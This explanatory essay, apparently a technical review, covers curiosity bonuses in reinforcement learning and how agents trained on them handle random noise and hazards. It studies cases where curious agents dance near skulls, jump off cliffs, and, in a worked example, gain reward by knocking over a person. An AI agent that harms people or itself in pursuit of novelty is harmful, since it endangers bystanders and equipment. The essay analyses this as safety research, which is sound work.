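Savinov and colleagues tested ICM itself, with PPO, in a 3D simulator called DMLab. Each episode took place in a new random maze and lasted the equivalent of two minutes. The agent earned 10 points whenever it reached the goal, then restarted from a random place. In the harder version, the agent never started in the same room as the goal.

The researchers then covered the lower right quarter of the agent's view with a "television". In one version it showed new static at every step, whatever the agent did. In another, the static changed only when the agent used a special action. In three more, that action chose at random from 3, 10 or 30 pictures of animals. The mean scores over 30 runs were:

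| Television | PPO, easier mazes | PPO + ICM, easier mazes | PPO, harder mazes | PPO + ICM, harder mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 23.8 | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| Static at every step | 11.6 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| Static changed by action | 9.8 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| 3 pictures | 11.5 | 10.0 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| 10 pictures | 10.9 | 10.5 | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| 30 pictures | 8.5 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 4.9 |

In the easier mazes, static reduced the ICM agent's score by about two thirds. PPO alone also lost more than half of its score, so curiosity cannot explain the whole drop. The television hid part of the view and may have made the images harder to learn from. The comparison is cleaner in the harder mazes, where static at every step barely changed the score of PPO alone but reduced the score with ICM from 11.2 to 6.0. ICM had improved on plain PPO without the television, but its mean was lower than plain PPO's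 with every type of television. Several of these gaps are smaller than the variation between runs.

ICM should ignore static that the agent can't influence, yet in the easier mazes it scored 7.7 with such static and 7.6 with static the agent controlled. This is hard to reconcile with the VizDoom result. The DMLab agents used PPO instead of A3C, saw new mazes and wall textures in every episode, and had settings tuned without noise, and the experiments don't isolate the effect of any of these differences. Savinov and colleagues were also promoting a competing method, though they first checked that their version of ICM matched the published VizDoom results. Still, the maze scores make ICM's resistance to uncontrollable noise look less dependable than the 2017 test suggested.

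### Unpredictable without being random

The DMLab agents also got stuck when there was no television. The simulator's standard actions include firing a weapon, which doesn't help agents reach the goal. In the harder mazes, agents with ICM learned to fire until they ran out of ammunition. Savinov and colleagues then removed the task reward and the firing action. ICM scored 87 on a measure of how much of the maze an agent covered, while PPO with no reward at all scored 217. Videos showed the ICM agents staying close to walls with varied textures. The researchers suspect that a small movement changes the view most when a wall is near, which makes the next image harder to predict.

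A textured wall is not random. A model with enough capacity and training could predict how it will look after a turn, but the bonus only registers that the present model fails. Burda and colleagues list four causes of a high prediction error:

- The model has seen too few similar examples.
- The outcome is random.
- The model lacks some necessary information, or is too limited to represent the answer.
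- Training fails to find the best predictions that the model could make.

Only the first makes prediction error useful as a guide to exploration. The others can all hold an agent in place.

Missing information can make a predictable pattern look random. Suppose a lamp repeats the pattern on, on, off, off. If the forward model receives only the current image and the lamp is on, the next image shows it on half the time. The best prediction is 0.5 and the squared error stays at 0.25, as for the coin. If the model also receives the previous image, the two images determine the lamp's position in the pattern, and the error can fall to zero. With only one image, the model faces *partial observability*: the state determines what happens next, but the observation shows only part of the state. Pathak and colleagues and Burda and colleagues used four-frame observations, which are enough for this lamp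 but not for one that changes every ten frames.

More memory lets the agent predict the lamp, and a larger network or longer training may let it predict the wall, but none of these helps with a fair coin. The agent cannot easily tell the three cases apart, because its prediction error stops falling in all of them. Hou and colleagues call separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty extremely challenging and consider robust exploration around noise an open problem.

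### Wasted effort or danger?

The harm in all these experiments was wasted effort. Agents scored less, saw less of the maze or used up ammunition. Getting stuck on noise is therefore usually a failure of competence, and it can even keep an agent away from danger. A robot stuck at the coin machine fails at its task, but it also stays away from the open stairwell.

Random noise becomes a safety problem when its source is a hazard. Suppose a loose cable in the maze whips about unpredictably when the robot touches it. Touching the cable changes the image in a way that reveals the robot's action, so ICM's encoder is likely to record the movement, and the forward model cannot learn to predict it. With an ordinary hazard, such as the stairwell, the surprise fades as the model learns what a fall looks like. With the cable, the robot would keep earning a bonus on every touch, and nothing would be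 subtracted for the damage.

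## Which bonuses resist noise, and are they any safer?

With several newer bonuses, the reward for visiting a source of randomness fades once the agent has sampled it often enough. Under one of these, the robot would eventually stop earning anything for touching the loose cable. But like the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), these bonuses have no term for damage, so a rare, predictable hazard still earns a bonus because it is unfamiliar.

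### Predicting something with a fixed answer

Random network distillation (RND) gives the agent a prediction problem in which chance plays no part. A *target* network f, with random weights that never change, turns each observation x into a list of numbers. A second network, f̂, trains to reproduce that list, and the bonus is its remaining error:

bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The same observation always has the same target, so training can bring the error down to zero. Burda and colleagues argue that this removes two of the four causes of prediction error. One is random outcomes, and the other is a model that lacks necessary information or is too limited. The designer can avoid both by choosing a target that the second network is able to copy.

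"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" reports a test on images of handwritten digits, in which the predictor f̂ was trained on many zeros and a varying number of examples of one other digit. The more examples of that digit it had seen, the smaller its error on new ones. If f̂ learned to copy the target network on every possible image, there would be no bonus left for novelty, but ordinary training did not generalise that far in this test.

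With RND as its only reward, an agent consistently found more than half of the rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*. With the game's score added to the reward, the best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms. It rarely finished the level, because that requires saving two of the four keys for the last two doors, and the bonus for saving them was too small.

RND's resistance to noise depends on the network's input. A coin machine shows only two images, and f̂ soon learns both. A screen of 200 random black or white pixels has 2²⁰⁰ possible images, or about 10⁶⁰, so almost every image the agent sees is new. Bhaskara and Wang tested RND in a grid world where such a screen fills the right half and the left half shows fixed patterns. The agent spent 52.8% of its last 5,000 steps in the left half when the network received only the agent's position, but 1.3% when the network received the screen.

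### Counting steps instead of errors

Savinov and colleagues based their *episodic curiosity* bonus on how far the agent has travelled from what it remembers. They trained a network to judge whether one observation is within k steps of another, using pairs that were close together in the agent's experience as positive examples and pairs that were far apart as negative ones. The agent compares its current observation with those in a memory that it empties after every episode. Each comparison gives a score between 0 (far) and 1 (near). The 90th percentile of these scores, C, goes into the formula:

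bonus = α(β − C)

Here α sets the size of the bonus, and β sets the score at which the bonus changes from positive to negative. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, an observation that scores 0.1 receives a bonus of 0.4, and one that scores 0.9 receives a bonus of −0.4. The agent stores an observation only if its bonus is above a threshold. If it stored every observation, each new one would be one step from the last one in memory, and nothing would look new.

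With episodic curiosity, changing a television channel should earn only a small bonus, however unpredictable the new picture is, because it takes one step. So should firing a weapon at a wall, the habit that held back ICM agents in the DMLab mazes. In the harder mazes, without a television, agents with episodic curiosity scored 24.7, or 40.5 if the distance network kept training alongside the policy, compared with 11.2 for ICM. With no task reward and no weapon, the episodic curiosity agents scored 492 on maze coverage, compared with 87 for ICM.

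All this depends on the network correctly estimating that a random picture is only one step away. Hou and colleagues tested EDT, a more recent bonus of the same family, which rewards distance from the nearest observation in memory. In a simple test with images of digits, it still gave larger bonuses for random changes than for predictable ones.

The choice of β also matters for safety. If familiar places have a negative bonus, an agent that can end its episode early may gain by doing so. With β = 0.5, a robot with nothing new left to see could get a higher total reward by falling down the stairwell than by continuing to collect negative bonuses. With β = 1 the bonus is never negative, and Savinov and colleagues recommend that value when episode length can vary. They recommend 0.5 when it is fixed.

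### Comparing several models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta proposed another remedy in 2019, in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*. The agent trains several forward models, an *ensemble*, and its bonus is the variance of their predictions:

bonus = variance of f₁(s, a), f₂(s, a), …, f_M(s, a)

This formula does not use the actual outcome. After enough tosses, every model predicts 0.5 for the coin, so they agree and the bonus is zero, even though none of them can predict a given toss. For a door that the robot has never opened, the models have no data to make their predictions agree, so their different starting weights lead to different guesses.

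The bonus for noise takes time to fade. If each model learned from its own n tosses, the variance between their predictions would be about 0.25/n, which is 0.025 after ten tosses and 0.00025 after a thousand. An ensemble also needs more computation, since the agent has to train and query every model in it.

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from 2025, puts this approach on a theoretical footing. Its bonus is the *expected information gain*, the amount by which the agent expects an action to reduce its uncertainty about how the environment works:

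bonus = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about the outcome. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew which model was right, so subtracting it removes the noise. Suppose there are two models. For the coin, both predict heads with probability 0.5, so both terms are 0.69 and the bonus is zero. For the door, one predicts a corridor with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.69, but each prediction has an entropy of 0.33, so the bonus is about 0.37.

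The paper proves that information gain tends to zero as data accumulate, so the bonus stops distorting the task in the long run. The proof assumes that the noise follows a bell curve and that the agent's initial beliefs do not rule out the true dynamics. A bonus for prediction error has no such guarantee. The paper also shows that, for an ensemble, expected information gain equals a standard measure of disagreement between the models' predicted distributions, so it is practical to compute.

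The experiments used the MountainCar control task, with noise that was stronger at high speed and near the bottom of the valley. While the car moved at random, the information bonus fell towards zero, but prediction error levelled off well above zero. The agent then planned by training its policy on imagined sequences of up to 100 steps. With the information bonus, it solved the task within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs. With a bonus for total entropy, which includes the noise, it did so in 8.

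The information bonus was not enough to produce this result without planning. When the noise had constant strength, PPO with the same bonus but no planning did no better than random movement within those 1,000 steps.

### Subtracting an estimate of the noise

Mavor-Parker, Young, Barry and Griffin (2022) kept prediction error and tried to take the noise out of it. Their method, the Aleatoric Mapping Agent (AMA), uses a network with two outputs: a prediction of the next state, f(s, a), and an estimate of how much that state varies at random, Σ(s, a). Hou and colleagues write the bonus as:

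bonus = ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖² − λΣ(s, a)

For the coin, the squared error and the variance are both 0.25, so the bonus is zero with λ = 1. With λ = 0.8, every toss keeps earning a bonus of 0.05, which never fades.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the variance, Σ. If Σ is too low, noise still earns a bonus, and if it is too high at an unopened door, the robot loses its incentive to open it. Hou and colleagues found that AMA needed about 400 training steps before its bonus for random digits disappeared. Until then, random changes earned a larger bonus than predictable ones, so an agent would have preferred the random ones.

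### Learning Progress Monitoring

Schmidhuber's second 1991 proposal was to reward improvement in the model. Burda and colleagues rejected such methods in 2018 because they took too much computation to scale. Hou and colleagues returned to the idea in September 2025 with Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), which needs only two networks.

The first is a forward model that predicts the next observation. LPM records its error, ε, as the logarithm of the mean squared error. The second network, the *error model* g, receives the current observation o and action a and estimates how large ε was before the forward model's latest update. The bonus is the difference:

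bonus = g(o, a) − ε

Training runs in cycles:

1. At each step, the agent acts, and the program compares the forward model's prediction with the result.
2. The program stores the transition in a large buffer and the error in a short queue. The bonus stays at zero until the queue is full.
3. After a fixed number of steps, the forward model trains on the buffer and the error model on the queue.

The errors in the queue date from before the update, so the error model learns to predict the old forward model's errors. Because ε is a logarithm, halving the error always gives a bonus of about 0.69, whether the error falls from 0.4 to 0.2 or from 0.004 to 0.002.

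The program could instead keep a copy of the old forward model and compare it directly with the new one. Hou and colleagues show that a single comparison can come out negative even when the model has learned something, so they use an average. They prove that the bonus is at least a fixed positive multiple of the information gained, and that the bonus is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. The proof assumes noise of constant size with a bell-shaped distribution, among other conditions. They call the bonus a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but a lower bound does not guarantee that more information always earns a larger bonus.

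The digit test shows most clearly that LPM removes the bonus for randomness. An image of a 0 always led to the same image, and an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's bonus reached zero for both transitions after about 150 steps, and it was not higher for the random one early on.

The researchers then placed agents in a 3D maze of three rooms with 2,176 possible states and no task reward. They ran it in three versions:

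- Nothing in the maze was random.
- A wall in the middle room showed new random pixels at every step.
- Standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph.

LPM visited the most states in both noisy versions: 1,434 with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs. EDT visited the most without noise, 1,276, though LPM's reported average implies it was only about seven states behind. Averaged over the three versions, LPM led the next method by 7.6%. LPM also visited more states with the noisy wall than without it. Noise should not help, so differences of this size may be partly due to chance or to the changed room.

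In the MountainCar test with the action that froze the car, the bonuses compared as follows:

| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Error in ICM's features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

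Every alternative lost a smaller share of its coverage to noise than ICM did. But LPM covered much less than ensemble disagreement without noise, and its six-point lead with noise is smaller than the 14.6-point standard deviation across its own runs. LPM's lower compute use and steadiness are therefore better reasons to choose it over an ensemble than how much it explores.

LPM also did best in four of six Atari games in which standing still could bring up a random photograph. In *Space Invaders*, this noise lowered LPM's score by 3.9%, while the method that did best without noise lost its entire score.

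### Curiosity-Critic

An update that improves the forward model in one place can make it worse in another, and a bonus based only on the latest transition does not register this. Bhaskara and Wang started from a more ambitious reward in April 2026. After each update, it adds up the improvement in the model's error over every transition the agent has ever experienced:

reward = sum over all past transitions of (error before the update − error after it)

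Computing this directly would mean testing the model on its whole history at every step. But most of the terms cancel when the rewards are added up over a training run. Suppose the error on one transition is 5 at the time of the visit and then falls to 4, 2 and 1 as training continues. The improvements are 1, 2 and 1, which add up to 4, the first error minus the last. Without discounting, the total reward is therefore the sum, over all visits, of the error at the visit minus the error at the end of training. This gives each step a reward of its own:

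bonus = current error − error that will remain after training

The second term lies in the future, so the agent has to estimate it. A small network, the *critic*, is trained to predict it using the error that remains just after each update. This is easier than predicting the observation, because the critic only has to learn how hard a transition is to predict. If its estimate for a noisy place is too low, the bonus there stays high, the agent keeps returning, and the extra visits correct the estimate.

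Other bonuses fit the same formula. Setting the second term to zero gives raw prediction error, as in ICM, and setting it to the error after a single update gives one-step learning progress. In practice, the critic's estimate also includes error that the forward model is too small to remove, so the bonus should fade both for a fair coin and for a textured wall that the model can't learn to predict.

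The test was the same 30 × 30 grid, where training cannot bring the error in the noisy half below about 7.07. Agents started on the noisy side of the boundary. After 35,000 steps, Bhaskara and Wang measured the model's average error on the left half alone, over five runs:

| Bonus | Final error | Share of last 5,000 steps in left half |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-Critic given the true noise level | 1.736 | 95.3% |
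| Curiosity-Critic with a neural critic | 1.858 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic with a lookup table | 1.912 | 32.0% |
| RND on position | 2.220 | 52.8% |
| None (random movement) | 2.348 | 42.6% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.939 | 32.2% |
| Visit counts | 5.588 | 58.7% |
| RND on the screen | 6.842 | 1.3% |
| Raw prediction error | 7.114 | about 0% |

The critic's estimate for the noisy cells came within 5% of the true value by step 400, long before the forward model had learned the patterns. The model's error fell below 3.0 after 13,400 steps with the neural critic, 21,700 with RND on position, and 34,400 with one-step learning progress.

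Four bonuses did worse than random movement. Bhaskara and Wang point out that random movement does well here because the grid has no walls and the agent starts next to the learnable half. Random movement would do much worse in a maze with obstacles. One-step learning progress did badly because a single update can produce a large apparent improvement even on noise. LPM is designed to avoid this problem by averaging.

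The researchers attribute the poor result for visit counts to time spent on noise. This can't be the whole explanation, since random movement spent less time in the left half and still ended with less than half the error. The researchers left out ICM and ensembles to compare only methods that use one model and the same representation. Curiosity-Critic's advantage has been shown only in a small grid with simple movement rules, and they name Atari games and VizDoom as next steps.

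### A coin, a door and a cliff edge

Suppose the robot's maze has a gap in its outer wall with a cliff beyond it. The robot has tossed the coin thousands of times but has never opened the door or approached the cliff. We score heads, a corridor behind the door, and a fall as 1, and the alternatives as 0. The door does lead to a corridor, and stepping over the edge always leads to a fall. The forward model predicts 0.5 in all three cases.

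Suppose the ensemble's five models all predict 0.5 for the coin, but 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for both the door and the cliff. Suppose Curiosity-Critic has a perfect critic and uses squared error. For LPM, suppose one update moves the forward model's prediction for both the door and the cliff from 0.5 to 0.8, and the robot then tries each again.

| Bonus | Coin | Door | Cliff edge |
|---|---|---|---|
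| Raw squared error | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| LPM, on the second visit | 0 | 1.83 | 1.83 |

The rows use different scales, so values can be compared only within a row. All three methods remove the bonus for the coin and keep the bonus for the door, as their designers intended. They also keep the bonus for the cliff, because the robot has something to learn there, as it does at the door. A fall is just another observation for the forward model to predict, so a better estimate of uncertainty cannot distinguish the cliff from the door.

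The methods differ in when the robot earns the bonus. Disagreement can be calculated before the outcome is observed, so an agent that plans ahead can anticipate the bonus for stepping off the edge before it has ever done so. LPM has no improvement to measure until the model has trained on a fall, so the robot would have to go over the edge twice to collect the full bonus. Thousands of simulated robots could easily do that, but the first fall might destroy a real one.

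Noise filters make one kind of hazard less attractive, because a robot's bonus for touching a loose cable fades. But the filter learns how random the cable is from the robot's own touches, and each touch can do damage.

### What the experiments measured

The main experiments on RND, episodic curiosity, Bayesian information gain, LPM and Curiosity-Critic report scores, rooms or states visited, goals reached and prediction errors, but not the number of accidents or broken safety constraints. Burda and colleagues noticed RND agents playing with dangerous objects but did not measure how often this happened.

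Several of the test environments contained something harmful. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, obstacles can kill the player, but neither Burda and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues compared how often agents with different bonuses died there. Savinov and colleagues used a DMLab task in which the agent gains points for collecting good objects and loses points for bad ones. PPO alone scored 9.41, PPO with ICM 9.39, and the two versions of episodic curiosity 9.53 and 9.60. Because these scores combine gains and losses, we can't tell from them how many bad objects each agent touched.

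Hou and colleagues tested PPO agents in Lava Crossing, a small grid world where the agent must reach a goal without stepping into deadly lava. They chose it partly because "excessive or unregulated curiosity can be detrimental" there. LPM and ICM had similar success rates, well above those of the other bonuses, so LPM's better handling of noise brought no clear advantage in this test. However, success rates don't distinguish agents that died in the lava from agents that ran out of time. Counting lava deaths during training, for ICM and LPM over the same number of steps, would have directly tested whether LPM, the newer bonus, is safer.

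## Does a curious agent seek danger or avoid it?

A curious agent can seek danger or avoid it, depending on how surprising the danger is compared with what the agent could see if it stayed alive. Most video games send a dead player back to scenes that the agent already predicts well, so agents trained on only a curiosity bonus tend to learn to survive. Yet researchers have also seen curious agents play beside hazards and jump off cliffs.

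### Survival without a reward for it

Pathak and colleagues trained an agent with ICM in *Super Mario Bros.* without any reward from the game, even for making progress, killing enemies or staying alive. The agent still learned to dodge and kill enemies and to cross more than 30% of the first level.

The researchers suggest this happened because an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game. Its forward model soon predicts that part well, and the bonus there falls to almost nothing. To keep receiving the bonus, the agent has to get past the enemies and reach new scenery.

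An agent may also avoid death simply because dying ends its rewards. Suppose it earns a bonus of 0.05 at every step until it dies. With a discount factor of 0.99, its return from living forever is 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5, compared with 0 once it is dead. This agent would learn to avoid death even if every scene in the game were equally familiar, because any positive reward per step favours a long episode over a short one. Pathak and colleagues write that a Mario agent receives no further rewards once it dies, which suggests that its returns did stop at death. If so, the incentive to prolong the episode may explain the dodging as much as curiosity does.

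### Removing the end-of-episode signal

Burda and colleagues separated the two explanations in a 2018 study. They trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two simulated robot tasks, a two-player version of *Pong*, and the Unity maze with and without its television.

A training program normally receives a "done" signal when an episode ends and counts all later reward as zero. Burda and colleagues argued that this signal reveals information about the task. In *Breakout*, for example, an agent that gets +1 for every step alive and 0 on death can reach a high score without curiosity.

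They therefore removed the signal, so that the return included rewards from the games that followed each death. Death was then "just another transition to the agent, to be avoided only if it is boring".

The agents avoided dying anyway, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict. In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, while running out of lives restores the full wall. An agent rewarded for finding unfamiliar patterns therefore has to keep the ball in play, which also earns points.

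The researchers used the game scores only to evaluate the agents. The curious agent outscored a randomly acting one in 75% of the Atari games when its features were learned by predicting actions, as in ICM, and in 70% when its features were random. The appendix gives figures of 71% and 67% for most of the training period. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

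However, the curious agents scored below random play in *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, and in a few environments they seemed to minimise the score. The researchers attribute this either to scores that have little to do with exploring or to poor exploration by the agent. In *Pong*, the agent's episodes kept getting longer while its score levelled off, because it was prolonging the rallies instead of winning them. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies grew so long that the Atari emulator malfunctioned.

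The results from Burda and colleagues are the best evidence that curiosity alone can teach an agent to survive. But they measured game scores, which are only a rough substitute for counting deaths. They also give much of the credit to game designers, who arrange their games so that skilled play leads to new scenes. A stairwell in a real building isn't designed that way.

The habit of surviving also depends on having new scenes to discover. Pathak and colleagues took the agent they had trained on Mario's first level and ran it on the third, where it covered an average distance of 319 in the game's units. After further training there on curiosity alone, it covered only 97. The agent had reached an obstacle it could not pass, and it already knew everything before that point, so its curiosity bonus was close to zero. With almost no reward to learn from, its policy slowly got worse.

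### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues saw the opposite in agents trained with random network distillation (RND), a bonus for failing to predict a fixed random network's output. In a section titled "Dancing with skulls", they report that once agents in *Montezuma's Revenge* had collected all the game rewards they could reliably get, they would often jump back and forth over a moving skull, move in between laser gates, and get on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall!*.

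They also plotted the RND bonus over one episode in which an agent passed through 17 rooms. Many of the spikes matched events that a human player would notice. Four coincided with losing a life and eight with narrowly escaping an enemy. Others came when the agent passed a difficult obstacle or picked up an object.

Burda and colleagues' tentative explanation is that dangerous states are hard to reach, so they may be rarer than safe ones in the agent's past experience. For example, with a count bonus of 1/√n, an agent that has stood beside a skull 100 times and in a corridor 10,000 times gets ten times the bonus beside the skull.

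The timing also has a plausible explanation. These agents' returns from the game's own rewards ended at death, but their returns from curiosity continued past it. An agent that still expected to score points would lose them by dying. Once it expected no more, only the curiosity bonus guided it.

The researchers noticed dancing with skulls while watching agents play. They did not measure how often it happened or compare these agents with ones that had no bonus. The agents used RND, not ICM, but the explanation would also apply to ICM, because its forward model is likely to make larger errors in situations it has rarely trained on.

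### When a fatal move pays more than a safe one

A small calculation shows how boredom with death and attraction to danger can come from the same formula. Suppose the robot stands at the edge of the stairwell with no extrinsic reward in reach. The value of a move is the bonus it pays now plus the discounted value of the place it leads to:

value of a move = bonus + 0.99 × value of what follows

Falling gives a bonus of 0.5, because the forward model has trained on almost no falls. The robot then restarts at the maze entrance, which is familiar and worth only 0.2 in future bonuses. Turning back gives a bonus of 0.05 and leads to parts of the maze worth 0.4 in future bonuses.

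- Falling: 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.698
- Turning back: 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.446

Training therefore favours the fall, and the robot learns to choose it. The bonus shrinks only as repeated deaths make falling familiar and therefore boring. When the bonus reaches 0.05, falling is worth 0.05 + 0.198 = 0.248, and the robot turns back.

With episodic returns, nothing follows a death, so the restart counts for zero:

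| Returns from curiosity | Falling, while new | Falling, once familiar | Turning back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-episodic | 0.698 | 0.248 | 0.446 |
| Episodic | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.446 |

Episodic returns make death less attractive, but here a new fall still has a slightly higher return than staying safe. They have a larger effect on how long the attraction lasts. Suppose each fall reduces the bonus for the next one by 1%. With non-episodic returns, the robot keeps choosing to fall until the bonus drops below 0.248, which takes 70 falls. With episodic returns, it stops once the bonus drops below 0.446, which takes 12 falls.

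In a real training run, the earliest falls would be accidents, because PPO learns only from moves the agent has tried. The bonus may also stay high for longer than the calculation implies, because training programs run many copies of the agent at once (Burda and colleagues typically used 128). If the program computes the bonuses for a whole batch before it trains the forward model, dozens of copies can fall while a fall still counts as new.

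The argument that death is boring also assumes that the robot restarts somewhere boring. If every episode began in a newly generated maze, the restart might be worth 0.4, as much as staying alive. Even a familiar fall would then be worth 0.05 + 0.396 = 0.446, the same as turning back, so the robot would have no reason to prefer either.

The robot also needs enough left to explore if it stays alive. If it has already explored everything it can reach, turning back might lead to places worth only 0.1, for a total of 0.149. A familiar fall is worth 0.248, so the robot would deliberately fall down the stairs to get the restart.

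### Bored by death but not by near misses

The skull-jumping agents mostly survived their games, and a near miss is a different purchase from a death. Suppose the robot can balance on the edge of the stairwell. Balancing pays a bonus of 0.3, because the robot rarely manages it, and carries a 10% chance of a fall. If the robot keeps its balance, it goes on to parts of the maze worth 0.4. We can assume that falls are already familiar and that their own bonus is negligible:

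0.3 + 0.99 × (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.676

This total is higher than the 0.446 for turning back and the 0.248 for a familiar fall. With episodic returns, it drops only to 0.656. An agent can therefore stop seeking death and still spend its time where death is likely. That fits both sets of observations, including the plotted episode, in which narrow escapes produced twice as many of the identified spikes as lost lives did. A robot that balances on the edge ten times has a 35% chance of never falling.

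The bonus for balancing should also fade, but it may fade more slowly than the bonus for falling, because balancing is difficult and the robot gains experience of it only when it succeeds.

### Places where trouble comes without effort

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, found ICM agents that did not learn to survive. They compared ICM and RND with SMiRL in several environments, without any task reward. SMiRL reverses the usual bonus by rewarding an agent for reaching states that are familiar from the current episode.

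In one group of tests, a simulated two-legged robot started out sliding towards a cliff, stood on a pedestal while the program pushed it and threw objects at it, or stood on a moving treadmill. The ICM and RND agents learned to jump off the cliff and the pedestal and to roll around on the treadmill, "maximizing the variety (and quantity) of falls". In *Tetris*, they built increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows, and their scores fell during training. They also got worse at avoiding fireballs in two VizDoom games. The SMiRL agents learned to brace themselves at the cliff edge, dodge fireballs and play *Tetris* without dying.

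Berseth and colleagues explain the contrast with a distinction between *stable* and *unstable* environments. In a stable environment, little happens until the agent does something skilful, so an agent looking for novelty has to acquire skills. In an unstable one, disruption arrives whether the agent acts or not. They measured this by comparing the entropy, or variety, of the states that different agents visited. The figures below are differences from an agent acting at random:

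| Environment | RND agent | SMiRL agent |
|---|---|---|
| *Tetris* | +1.5 | −11.9 |
| VizDoom, *TakeCover* | −1.2 | −7.3 |
| VizDoom, *DefendTheLine* | −0.3 | −43.1 |
| *Berzerk* | +17.2 | −2.9 |
| *Gravitar* | +30.8 | −26.5 |

In *Berzerk* and *Gravitar*, the RND agent found far more variety than random play did. In *Tetris* and the VizDoom games, it found about as much as random play, because random play already produced a lot of variety. Keeping order in those games takes skill, and a novelty bonus gives the agent no reason to learn that skill.

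This helps reconcile the Mario results with the cliff jumping. In Mario, an agent that survives reaches new parts of the level. A robot that keeps its balance on a pedestal sees much the same thing at every step, and falling is the most varied thing it can do. It can also tumble in many different ways, which may keep the falls from becoming familiar.

Berseth and colleagues chose these environments for their instability and were promoting a rival to curiosity bonuses. They also trained with algorithms other than PPO. They argue that the real world is closer to their unstable environments than to most games, but their experiments do not test that claim. Still, their tests included ICM itself and show that the survival seen in Mario does not carry over to every environment.

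An agent can also die without being drawn to death. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) counted deaths in a small grid world with walls, slippery ice, and lava that ended the episode. The agent started in a corner behind a bottleneck of walls and lava. It could reach a larger area beyond the bottleneck by a short route across the ice or a longer, more reliable one.

Each agent ran five times, for 10,000 steps each time. The agent rewarded for expected information gain explored the most thoroughly. But it often died, because it kept going onto the ice to learn how it would slide, and slid into the lava next to the ice.

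Mantiuk and colleagues compared this with a reward for *empowerment*, which measures how much an agent's choice of action determines what happens next. Empowerment is ln 3, or about 1.10, if three actions reliably lead to three different states, and zero if all three lead to the same state. The agent rewarded for empowerment alone avoided death completely, but only by staying at its starting point. Adding the two rewards gave a better ratio of states discovered to deaths than either alone. The benefit was smaller in a more complex agent that learned its own representation of the grid from images.

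### What the sum leaves out

The argument that a curious agent avoids danger treats death as a loss of time. Burda and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who is playing a video game and attempts a difficult manoeuvre to reach what she suspects is a secret room. She will probably lose the game, but finding the room would satisfy her curiosity. If she gave no value to anything after a "game over", she might be too cautious to try. What she actually loses is the time it takes to play through the beginning again. The researchers use this argument to support non-episodic returns for exploration in simulated environments, and I think it is a good argument in that setting.

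The robot had to fall 70 times before its curiosity bonus for falling faded, or 12 times with episodic returns. This requires resetting the robot after each fall, which may not be possible outside a simulator, where the first fall could destroy it.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out that reinforcement learning researchers often assume an *ergodic* environment, in which an agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Their paper, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, examines what happens to an *asymptotically optimal* agent without this assumption. Such an agent's performance eventually approaches the best possible from wherever it finds itself, in any environment that a computer could simulate.

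Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, any given event will either happen or become inaccessible. Applied to the agent's destruction, this means the agent will end up either destroyed or unable to reach any situation in which it could be destroyed. They call an agent in the second condition incapacitated, since anything able to act in the real world can also destroy itself. The theorem assumes that no course of action leads to near-perfect rewards forever.

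The reasoning is that an agent with such a guarantee can never rule out that a neglected option leads to something better, so it has to keep trying everything. If each try carries a 1% chance of destruction, the agent's chance of survival is about 37% after 100 tries and about 0.004% after 1,000. An agent caught in a trap still counts as optimal if no other policy could do better from inside it.

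An agent that combines PPO with ICM has no guarantee of this kind, so the theorem does not imply that it will destroy itself. The theorem does apply to BayesExp and Inq, two theoretical agents that explore by seeking expected information gain. More broadly, it suggests that results proved or measured in a world with resets may not hold without them.

The sum also leaves out everyone else. Boredom deters the robot from dying because death cuts it off from new scenes. If the robot knocks over a shelf, or a person, it can carry on exploring. Suppose the crash is as surprising as a first fall:

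0.5 + 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.896

This is the highest value of any option in the example, well above the 0.698 for a new fall. Using episodic returns doesn't change it, because the episode continues. The Mario agent's behavior can be interpreted the same way. It learned to kill enemies as well as dodge them, and its reward favored dodging only if that led to more surprises.

### Practising near hazards

Arguably, an agent has to practise some dangers to get past them. Pathak and colleagues report that their Mario agent stopped making progress partly because of a pit 38% of the way through the level. Jumping over it takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. An agent that gets each press right 80% of the time would clear a 15-press jump about once in 28 attempts. All the other attempts end in death, and the agent gets no sign that the level continues beyond the pit.

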